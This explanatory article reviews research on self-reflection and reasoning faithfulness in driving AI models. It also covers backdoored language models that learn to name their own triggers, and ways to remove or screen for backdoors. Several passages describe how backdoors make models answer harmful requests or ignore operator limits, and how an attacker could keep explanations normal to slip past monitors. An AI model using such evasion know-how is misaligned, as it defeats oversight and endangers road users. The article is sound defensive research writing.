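Peng and colleagues trained on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries and tested on about 73,000 samples. The table shows results for models that received no information about the car's intended route. Both errors are ADEs, one for the best of six trajectories and one for all six. The collision rate is the share of trajectories that would hit another road user within five seconds if the others moved as recorded.

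| Model | Minimum error | Average error | Collision rate | Cases with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.9283 m | 1.8284 m | 2.44% | None |
| Plan without reflection | 0.8411 m | 1.6216 m | 2.24% | None |
| Plan with optional reflection | 0.7650 m | 1.5606 m | 1.91% | 14.8% |
| The same after a second round of training | 0.7647 m | 1.5032 m | 1.94% | 8.3% |

Optional reflection lowered the minimum error by 9% and the collision rate by 15%, compared with a model that only wrote plans. But much of the improvement seems to come from extra training on difficult scenes. When the team trained the plan-writing model further on the same selected scenes, without the written reflections, its minimum error fell to 0.7906 metres, about two thirds of the reduction achieved with optional reflection. Its average error was 1.504 metres, lower than the first reflecting model's.

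Switching off the reflections in the finished model had a similarly mixed effect. The minimum error rose from 0.7650 to 0.7897 metres, but the average error fell from 1.5606 to 1.4890 metres. Reflection may make the six trajectories more varied, which improves the best one and worsens the typical one. A car can follow only one trajectory, and which of the six is best isn't known in advance.

### Forcing the model to reflect every time

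When Peng and colleagues made the model reflect in every case, the minimum error rose to 0.9319 metres and the average error to 2.1144 metres. That minimum error is worse than when the model wrote a plan and never questioned it, and about the same as when it had no plan. The errors rose because the revisions made the plans worse. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the human's plan, the model's plans scored 0.9132 before forced reflection and 0.8565 after it. When the model could decide whether to reflect, its plans improved slightly, from 0.9153 to 0.9212.

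The training data may explain this. The examples with reflections came from scenes where the first plan had led to poor driving, and the model had instructions to reflect only if it thought its plan was wrong. A model forced to reflect on a good plan is therefore likely to find fault with it and change it.

A defence would have to make the model question its plan at every step, because a trigger can appear at any time. Letting the model decide when to reflect is risky. Counterfactual VLA reflects most often in difficult situations, such as turns and lane changes, and rarely when it is just following another car, so a trigger on a quiet road might not prompt any reflection. An attacker who controls the training could also teach the model to skip it. Forcing reflection at every step avoids this risk but makes ordinary driving worse. It also more than doubles the average output length, from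 113 to 257 tokens, which takes time.

Frequent reflection doesn't have to be this harmful, however. For a version that received route information, the team had the larger model write reflections for every scene, including those where the first plan was already good. The resulting model reflected in 67% of cases and had a minimum error of 0.6811 metres. The version trained on selected scenes reflected in 22% of cases and had an error of 0.6712 metres, while the one that never reflected had an error of 0.7263 metres. A model intended to check every plan would probably need many examples in which the right conclusion is to leave the plan alone, though in this test the extra reflections did not lower the minimum error below that of the version trained on selected scenes.

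### Two different what-if questions

Counterfactual VLA predicts what would happen if it followed its plan, but a defence against spurious cues and triggers has to determine what the model would do if the cue were absent.

A clear advantage of asking about consequences is that nobody needs to know the cue. If a sticker on a wall makes a car plan to accelerate towards a pedestrian, a sound assessment would reject the plan. But the same network writes the plan and the assessment, using the same images. If the sticker also affects how the network describes the road, the assessment may approve the plan. An attacker could also tie the trigger to the revised plan instead of the first one. Some bad plans also look reasonable, since a robot can carry the wrong object to the wrong place without doing anything that seems dangerous.

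Reflection can make a model rely on the wrong cue. Peng and colleagues describe a failure in which another vehicle had cut in ahead of the car at an intersection. The model first planned to wait about three seconds and then drive on, much like the human driver, who set off after 4.5 seconds. After reflecting on the red traffic light, it changed the plan to stay put for the full 6.4 seconds. Peng and colleagues say the model reacted to the light and ignored the vehicle, which was the main reason to wait. Asking what the car should do if the light were not in view would have addressed this mistake.

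Peng and colleagues presented the work at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2026. They report no test on a model with a planted trigger, either in the paper or in its supplement. The closest evidence on whether the method could defend against such triggers comes from language models.

### Asking a language model about a cue

Researchers can ask a language model directly whether its answer depends on a cue. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) planted hints in prompts and asked models, "If the hint were removed from the prompt, would your answer change?" They trained the models on thousands of measured results from other edits. In one case, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after two of the code's parameters were renamed. The training also made the models much better at answering the question about hints,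 which it had not included.

A model can also learn to answer the counterfactual question as part of its reasoning. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a user's opinion led a model to answer "no" to a question about ethics. After training, the model gave reasons for "yes", the answer it gave when the prompt contained no opinion. It then wrote that it was deferring to the user and answered "no".

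Evidence is mixed on how well models without special training can explain what their answers depend on. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help other models predict what it will do on altered inputs. But *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found models unreliable at identifying which alteration would change their answer.

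Karvonen and colleagues point out that someone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. Likewise, a robot developer who knows to ask about a red mug can remove the mug from the image. A verbal answer would be far more useful if it named a cue that nobody had suspected.

### Whether a backdoored model can name its trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this ability on small language models with five different backdoors. The triggers were words, phrases or strings of characters. Each test gave the model a request that would lead to bad behaviour if the trigger were added. The prompt explained what a backdoor is and asked the model to work out its own trigger.

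Their measure, AWARENESS@k, takes k guesses for each request and keeps the one closest to the real trigger. If s is the trigger and s′ is the best guess, the score is

|s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s|,

the number of elements the two share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over 100 requests. If the trigger has three words and the guess contains two of them plus a wrong one, the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

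With five guesses per request, the backdoored models scored at most 0.008. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A leads to B often can't infer A from B. They tried adding reversed training examples, in which the model has to produce the request that led to a given response. Two models tested with 200 guesses per request scored only 0.02 and 0.042.

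They then added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, and software inserts it into ten requests and counts how often the backdoored model misbehaves. The reward for a guess is

R = R_attack · (1 + R_length) / 2,

where R_attack is the share of requests on which the guess worked, and R_length falls from 1 for a single token to about one half for 20 tokens. A five-token guess that works on eight of ten requests has an R_length of 0.9, so it earns 0.8 × 1.9 / 2 = 0.76. Because good guesses are rare at first, the software stores them and reuses them in later rounds. In one run without this store, the model produced the correct trigger 13 times but never settled on it.

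After this training, the scores for the five backdoors ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. For four of them, the reward jumped within a short stretch of training. The lowest score was for a trigger made of one character repeated ten times. The model had found that five repetitions were enough.

Each model made about 8,000 guesses (100 requests, ten passes and eight guesses at a time) and learned from the results of testing them, so this is not pure introspection. What the model had already learned also mattered, because reinforcement learning failed when Shen and colleagues skipped the reversed examples.

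### Removing the backdoor or screening for it

To remove a backdoor, Shen and colleagues inserted the model's five most promising guesses at the trigger into requests, paired those requests with safe responses and retrained the model on them. To screen for a trigger without retraining, they had a second language model check each incoming prompt for the recovered trigger or anything similar. The last column of the table shows an earlier screening method, Chain-of-Scrutiny, which prompts the model to write out its reasoning and flags any mismatch between the reasoning and the answer.

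| Effect of the trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after retraining | Screening accuracy | Accuracy of reasoning check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 79.4% | 4.7% | 99.8% | 52.6% |
| Answers harmful requests (second attack) | 67.3% | 5.1% | 91.6% | 49.4% |
| Ignores limits set by the operator | 85.4% | 4.9% | 99.2% | 48.6% |
| Writes gibberish | 100% | 4.5% | 89.0% | 49.8% |
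| Writes insecure code | 53.6% | 0% | 100% | 53.5% |

Attack success is the share of triggered requests that produce the bad behaviour. Half the prompts in the screening test contained a trigger, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the reasoning check did hardly better. This suggests that a backdoored driving model's written reflections may not reveal the trigger, although these language models had no training in questioning their own answers.

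Like *Neural Cleanse*, the retraining shows the model the trigger together with the right behaviour. It worked even though the original poisoned examples were still in the training data, but the guesses had to be accurate. With guesses from models that had not been through reinforcement learning, attack success stayed between 39% and 100%. Retraining also had a drawback for some models. One model's score on a test of unnecessary refusals fell from 86.8% to 70.4%.

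The method assumes the defender knows what bad behaviour to look for. It also uses the poisoned training data to make the reversed examples, so it suits a company that has trained a model on data from untrusted sources. Someone who has only downloaded the finished model could not follow the same procedure.

Later methods ask the model to describe its hidden behaviour, so the tester does not need to know it in advance. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. They tested it on nine models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher. Seven identified the harmful behaviour at least once but did not mention the cipher. The equivalent for a robot would be to report that it sometimes drops things but not mention the mug.

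Such reports can also be confidently wrong. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the same add-on on other models. It always identified a habit of inserting French phrases into English answers, but never a habit of switching to French altogether. When the model had the switching habit, at least 99% of the add-on's reports described a behaviour the model did not have. Their method, which trains a separate add-on for each model, lowered the overall rate of invented behaviours from 59% to 29%.

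### From words to images and movements

These results may not carry over to robots and vehicles. A language model can write out its trigger exactly, and software can paste that guess into a prompt to test it. A driving model could perhaps write "red mug", but it has no words for a particular block of pixels. To test "red mug", someone would have to turn the phrase into an image, and the trigger might work only for mugs of a certain shade or size.

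Models also seem to be worse at reporting visual influences than textual ones. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked vision-language models which of two objects was closer to the camera. They added misleading cues to the text, such as a hint, or to the image, such as a thicker box around one object. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mentioned the visual cues less often than the textual ones, even when the cues had changed their answers. Other models almost never mentioned either kind.

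In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested whether ten vision-language models could predict how a missing input would affect their answers. In one task, the models answered 55 driving questions using three of a car's six camera views and predicted what they would answer with all six. In the median test, 28.7% of the answers changed when the other views were added, while the models predicted a change in less than 10% of cases. Across four tasks, actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of 80 tests, and in the other two no answers changed. The prompt reminded the models that they could repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing, which may have led them to predict fewer changes. But when the researchers reworded or removed the reminder for two models, actual changes still outnumbered predicted ones in 52 of 64 tests. A model that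 misjudges the effect of adding three camera views may well misjudge the effect of removing one object, which is a much smaller change.

Continuous actions are also harder to judge. Shen and colleagues could use a language model to judge whether a response was harmful, but a steering angle of five degrees may be right on one road and dangerous on another, so a judge would need to know the right action for each scene. With an attack such as BadVLA, which makes the arm fail in no particular way, the judge might have to watch the whole task. Testing 8,000 guesses ten times each would then take 80,000 attempts, which is feasible only in a fast simulator. The search could also give a wrong guess a high score. The model trained to write insecure code produced many ordinary phrases that had the same effect as its trigger, and a robot arm may fail for many reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

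Many robot policies can't describe their actions. Peng and colleagues note that most VLAs represent actions in a form that has no connection to language, which is why they had to add written plans. A developer could adapt the method to policies without written plans by having a separate model suggest objects, adding each one to recorded scenes, and measuring how much the policy's action changes. This search would find the trigger only if it was among the suggested objects.

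## Whether stated reasons change what a vehicle does

Written self-critique makes a driving model safer only if it affects where the car goes. Counterfactual VLA drove more accurately when it could revise its plans, but the improvement doesn't prove that the car's path followed the revisions. Other groups have tested this link directly by training driving models with and without written reasoning and by editing the reasoning of trained models.

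In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built a set of about 50,000 driving examples from which they could remove each kind of information separately. A vision-language model received camera images and text giving the car's speed, its movements over the last three seconds and its route, then wrote out its reasoning and a path for the next three seconds. The team trained several versions of this model and scored them out of 100 on recorded drives and in a simulator.

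| What the model had in training and testing | Recorded drives | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text inputs and written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and text inputs | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Text inputs only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and written reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The model that drove without images or reasoning did as well as the others, so continuing the car's recent motion was enough for a high score. Extra training that rewarded accurate paths and properly formatted reasoning did not improve these results. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that the written reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan.

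To find out whether a model's stated reasoning affects its driving, one has to change the reasoning of the finished model and keep everything else the same. Comparing separately trained models can't settle the question. A model trained with reasoning may base its path on what it wrote and still drive no better than a model trained without reasoning, which may have learned to plan well from its other inputs. If the model trained with reasoning does drive better, training on explanations might have improved its internal features even if the finished model doesn't use the text.

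Song and colleagues ran one test of this kind. They replaced the driving decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the scores barely changed, at 92.39 and 92.17. But the score for recorded drives has generous pass marks, such as an average error below 8 metres, so a path could shift by a few metres without losing points.

The tests of the text inputs provide stronger evidence. Adding a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's speed moved the end of the path by 5.89 metres on average, more than twice as far as that speed would have carried the car. The researchers also mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent movements, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, the model wrote reasoning that suited the real scene and then planned a path in the opposite direction. The car's recorded motion can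 evidently override the reasoning when the two conflict.

### Editing a finished model's reasoning

Manalu and colleagues measured how far the path itself moves when the reasoning changes. They tested four finished models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. All four write about the scene before they produce a path, from a single sentence in the Alpamayo models to a series of questions and answers in ORION. The team edited this text, gave it back to the model with the same images and motion data, and let the model produce a new path. They made five kinds of edit:

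- **Delete** removes the text.
- **Filler** replaces it with meaningless tokens of the same length.
- **Swap** inserts a decision from another scene.
- **Rewrite** has a language model change the decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right.
- **Negate** contradicts the decision with a fixed form of words.

A path may shift slightly whenever the wording changes, even if the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

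Δ = D(a_edit, a_own) − D(a_paraphrase, a_own).

Here a_own is the path the model produces from its own unedited reasoning, and D is the average displacement between two paths. If a rewritten decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres. For comparison, the team also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives averages in metres on two driving datasets, DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV.

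| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
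| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of normal text mattered more than the decision it contained. For Alpamayo-1.5, the decision mattered more. Deleting its reasoning made almost no difference to the path, but all three ways of changing the decision moved it. The rewrite had the largest effect, moving the path 19.46% as much as blanking the cameras did. Alpamayo-R1, which has the same design but lacks the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo-1.5 received, responded clearly only to the rewrite.

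A test that only deleted Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning text would have made the text seem irrelevant, because the model can still plan from the cameras. Removing one visual cue at a time misses redundant cues for the same reason. The text does have some influence when it contradicts the cameras.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasoning and action is weak, but their comparison with blank cameras may exaggerate how weak it is. Nudging right instead of left might move a car by only a metre or two, whereas a car with blank cameras may miss a whole turn. It would be fairer to compare the change in path with the change that the new decision calls for. The distances also don't show whether the path moved towards the rewritten decision.

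### Agreement without dependence

The same study checked whether the models' unedited paths matched the direction stated in their reasoning. When AutoVLA's reasoning called for a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both about the rate expected by chance.

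AutoVLA's paths thus agree with its reasoning but hardly change when somebody alters that reasoning, while Alpamayo-1.5's paths do change but often don't go in the stated direction. The agreement in AutoVLA could have a common cause, since the model also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left would lead to both a sentence about turning left and a path that turns left. Some of the disagreement in the Alpamayo models may come from the test, which looks only at the side on which the path ends. A car that nudges right around a stopped truck on a left-hand bend would still end up on the left.

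Manalu and colleagues then edited the images instead of the text. They took an object that the model's reasoning had named as relevant, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from every camera view, along with its shadow and reflections. They erased 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. The models then generated new reasoning and planned new paths from the edited images.

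None of the new explanations treated the missing object as still there, but the path did not always follow the new explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right because of a truck. With the truck gone, its explanation changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. Anyone who checked only the text would have concluded that the truck determined the car's path. The team found such mismatches by inspecting the results and did not report how common they were.

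### When the words are the better plan

A mismatch between a model's stated reasoning and its path doesn't show which is wrong. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) checked whether the steering and acceleration described in each model's reasoning matched its path. They tested ten models on 1,000 unusual scenes, including roadworks, accidents and bad weather. Everything matched in only 3% to 50% of scenes, depending on the model. The measure is strict, since a scene fails if even one of four actions doesn't match. Even so, Alpamayo 2, which planned the best paths, fully matched its reasoning in only 14% of scenes.

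Wagner and colleagues also turned the described actions into paths, using a simple model of how a car moves. For eight of the ten driving models, these paths scored better than the models' own. Excluding ties, the path built from the description scored better in 86% of AutoVLA's scenes, but in only 46% of Alpamayo 1.5's and 38% of Alpamayo 2's. The gains were largest for the models whose own paths were poorest, so some of the improvement may come from the motion model's smooth, drivable paths rather than from better decisions.

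Hiding the reasoning from the part of the model that generates the path had little effect on the planning score, which runs from 0 to 10. The score rose from 4.69 to 4.81 for Alpamayo 1.5 and from 5.06 to 5.10 for Alpamayo 2. AutoVLA's score rose from 3.13 to 3.30 when it wrote no reasoning. OneVL's written reasoning can't affect its path, because the model derives the path from internal steps that come before the text. Removing those steps lowered its score slightly, from 3.91 to 3.85.

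The team also made the two Alpamayo models produce nonsense by increasing the randomness of their word choice. This harmed planning much less than it harmed the match between words and path. A rewritten decision does move Alpamayo-1.5's path, but nonsense doesn't specify a different manoeuvre, so the model may rely on its camera input instead, as it seems to do when the text is missing.

### Recognising a pedestrian without braking enough

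A mismatch between a model's stated reasoning and its planned path matters most when the reasoning is right and the path is dangerous. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested six driving models by inserting pedestrians and stationary cars into real driving scenes, directly in the vehicle's path. The original and edited images differ only in the object and its shadow, so each pair is a counterfactual check on a cue that should change the action. Most of the models barely reacted. When a pedestrian walked into AutoVLA's path, for example, its planned path moved by less than 5 centimetres on average in 34.9% of cases.

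The two Alpamayo models reacted most and were the only ones that consistently wrote reasoning about the scene. In 1,045 scenes similar to their training data, they usually mentioned an inserted pedestrian and wrote that the car should slow down or stop. But when someone was standing where the car would be in two seconds, only 38% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans and 18% of Alpamayo 2's were safe, even though emergency braking could have prevented a collision in all of these scenes.

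Theodoridis and colleagues swapped the reasoning between the original and edited scenes to separate the effect of the words from that of the images. Paths were safer when the object was visible than when it appeared only in the reasoning. But when the object was visible, the reasoning written for that scene led to safer paths than the reasoning written for the empty road, so the words had some effect of their own.

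The team also replaced the models' reasoning with ready-made sentences. When Alpamayo 1.5 was told to stop immediately, its share of plans without a collision rose by 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the object, but more than half of the plans still ended in a collision. Telling it to accelerate or resume speed made its plans less safe. None of the sentences changed Alpamayo 2's share of collision-free plans by more than 2.6 points.

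Alpamayo 2 might respond more to its own reasoning. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore added an attention test, which hides the reasoning from the part of the model that generates the path. Wagner and colleagues masked the reasoning in the same way, and this left Alpamayo 2's planning almost unchanged.

Training the action directly worked much better, at least in ReCogDrive, a different model that produces a path without writing any reasoning. Theodoridis and colleagues retrained only the part that generates the path, using 11,742 edited scenes with a hazard ahead and artificial paths in which the vehicle braked for it. They mixed in equal numbers of ordinary scenes and scenes with the same objects beside the path, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake for every inserted object. Showing the model the hazard increased the share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points before this training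 and by 41.4 points afterwards. The score for ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0 out of 100.

The retrained model also braked for animals, which had not appeared in the edited training scenes. The team had left the vision-language part unchanged, so that part must already have contained useful information about whether the road was blocked. Before retraining, the model had not learned to brake hard, which ordinary driving data rarely include.

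### A changed explanation as a warning

Explanations may still be useful as a warning, even if they don't determine the path. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog, darkness and glare to Alpamayo-R1's camera images in 1,996 driving scenes, then compared the resulting explanations and paths with those from the clean images. The path moved by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed and by 4.1 metres when it stayed exactly the same.

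These distances are larger than average displacement errors would be, because the paper defines them as the square root of the sum of the squared gaps at all 64 points of the path. Dividing by the square root of 64 gives a typical gap of about 2.7 metres per point when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when it did not. That difference is still large, but it doesn't mean the car would have ended up 20 metres off course. The average error relative to the human driver's path rose by at most 0.30 metres under any disturbance, so many of the changed paths were probably not much worse.

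Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested an alarm that goes off whenever the explanation changes. It caught 64.7% of the cases in which the path moved by more than 5 metres on their measure, and went off in 10.2% of the others. With light noise, it caught 78.7% of the large changes and had a false-alarm rate of 4.1%, compared with 63.3% and 27.1% with the heaviest noise.

They describe the relationship as a correlation, which a common cause would explain. If fog hides the car in front, the model may write that the road is clear and also plan to drive faster, because both outputs depend on the same poor view. The explanation would be a useful warning even if the planned path didn't depend on it. A common cause also fits the editing experiments, in which changing only the text had a much smaller effect than removing the camera view.

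An alarm based on the vehicle's stated explanation fails if the path changes and the explanation doesn't. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Feng and colleagues that small changes to Alpamayo-R1's images can alter its actions, and even cause a collision, without changing its explanation. A backdoor trigger could have the same effect, and an attacker who controls the training has a reason to keep the explanation normal.

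The alarm also needs a clean version of each image for comparison. A car in fog doesn't have one, and if it did, it could compare the two paths directly and ignore the explanations. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest watching for sudden changes in the explanation, or training a small classifier to recognise suspicious explanations, but they have not tested either idea.

One result from Priyadershi and Frtunikj points to a benefit from the reasoning itself. When they stopped Alpamayo-R1 from writing explanations, its average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. In Wagner and colleagues' tests, however, hiding the reasoning slightly improved Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2. The two studies used different models and scenes, and Manalu and colleagues' results suggest that the model matters. In their tests, deleting the text moved Alpamayo-R1's path 0.219 metres more than paraphrasing it did, but moved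 Alpamayo-1.5's path only 0.005 metres more. Filler text moved Alpamayo-R1's path only 0.027 metres more than a paraphrase did, so the model may mainly need some text in the usual place. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that they would need to test dummy text of the same length to rule this out.

The link between stated reasons and driving can be stronger in other designs. Counterfactual VLA drove much more accurately with a plan based on the human driver's path, so its path depends on the written plan. Such plans are more specific than most explanations, though. The plan in this test also contained information about the right path, and the result doesn't show how the model would act if its own reflection contradicted its visual input.

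### Letting stated facts veto a path

A developer can also make stated reasons affect what the vehicle does by adding a rule that enforces them. Jain and colleagues did this with Drive-JEPA, a planner that proposes 32 paths and picks the one it scores highest. They left the planner unchanged and trained a separate vision-language model to fill in a fact sheet on the scene's traffic lights, lanes, other road users and free distance ahead.

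A fixed set of rules then rejects any path that contradicts the sheet. A path fails if it:

- goes more than half a metre outside the free width of the road;
- comes within half a metre of another road user;
- enters an oncoming lane;
- crosses the stop line at a red light; or
- runs more than 3 metres past the free distance.

The planner selects the highest-ranked of the remaining paths, so every change has a stated reason that someone can check. For comparison, Jain and colleagues also fed the fact sheet to two learned components. One re-ranked the planner's paths, and the other was a retrained version of the part of the planner that produces them.

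The table shows scores out of 100 on a set of difficult scenes, where the planner alone scored 41.2. The matched control makes the planner take its next-best path in the same scenes where the rules would change its path, but without using any facts. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Use of the facts | Score | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, model's facts | 43.6 | No rules | +2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) |
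| Rules, model's facts | 43.6 | Facts from another scene | +3.5 (1.0 to 5.9) |
| Rules, model's facts | 43.6 | Matched control | +2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Rules, exact facts | 45.6 | Matched control | +3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |
| Input to re-ranking | 35.5 | Re-ranking without facts | −1.1 (−2.9 to 0.6) |
| Input to retrained planner part | 39.4 | Same part without facts | −1.4 (−3.4 to 0.6) |

The rules helped, but the comparison with the matched control does not settle whether the model's facts were responsible. Facts taken directly from maps and annotations gave a clearer benefit, which suggests that accuracy matters. The simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of the 1,221 scenes where the rules changed the path. The model that wrote the facts also missed about a third of red lights in ordinary recordings.

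When Jain and colleagues removed the facts, the re-ranking component changed its choice in more than a third of scenes. The facts therefore affected its choices, but they did not improve its driving. Both learned components scored below the original planner, though a better design might make better use of the same information.

The value of the facts also depended on how well the planner already drove. Jain and colleagues raised its score on the difficult scenes to 51.8 by adding two components that don't use the facts. Limiting the car's travel to the stated free distance then added only 0.3 points and lowered the score on ordinary scenes by 2.0. The limit helped in the few ordinary scenes where the original planner had made a serious mistake, but distances taken from other scenes helped there about as much. The benefit may therefore have come simply from stopping sooner.

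Jain and colleagues did not test the rules against a planted trigger. Using a separate model to write the facts could help, because a trigger hidden in the planner would not necessarily affect it. If the planner chose a path through a pedestrian, the rules could reject it as long as the other model had reported the pedestrian. The rules would not stop a backdoored car from taking the wrong exit, since that breaks none of the five. And if every proposed path breaks a rule, the system returns to the planner's original choice, so a trigger that made all 32 paths break a rule would still succeed. Braking would be safer then, provided the car can stop without causing another accident.
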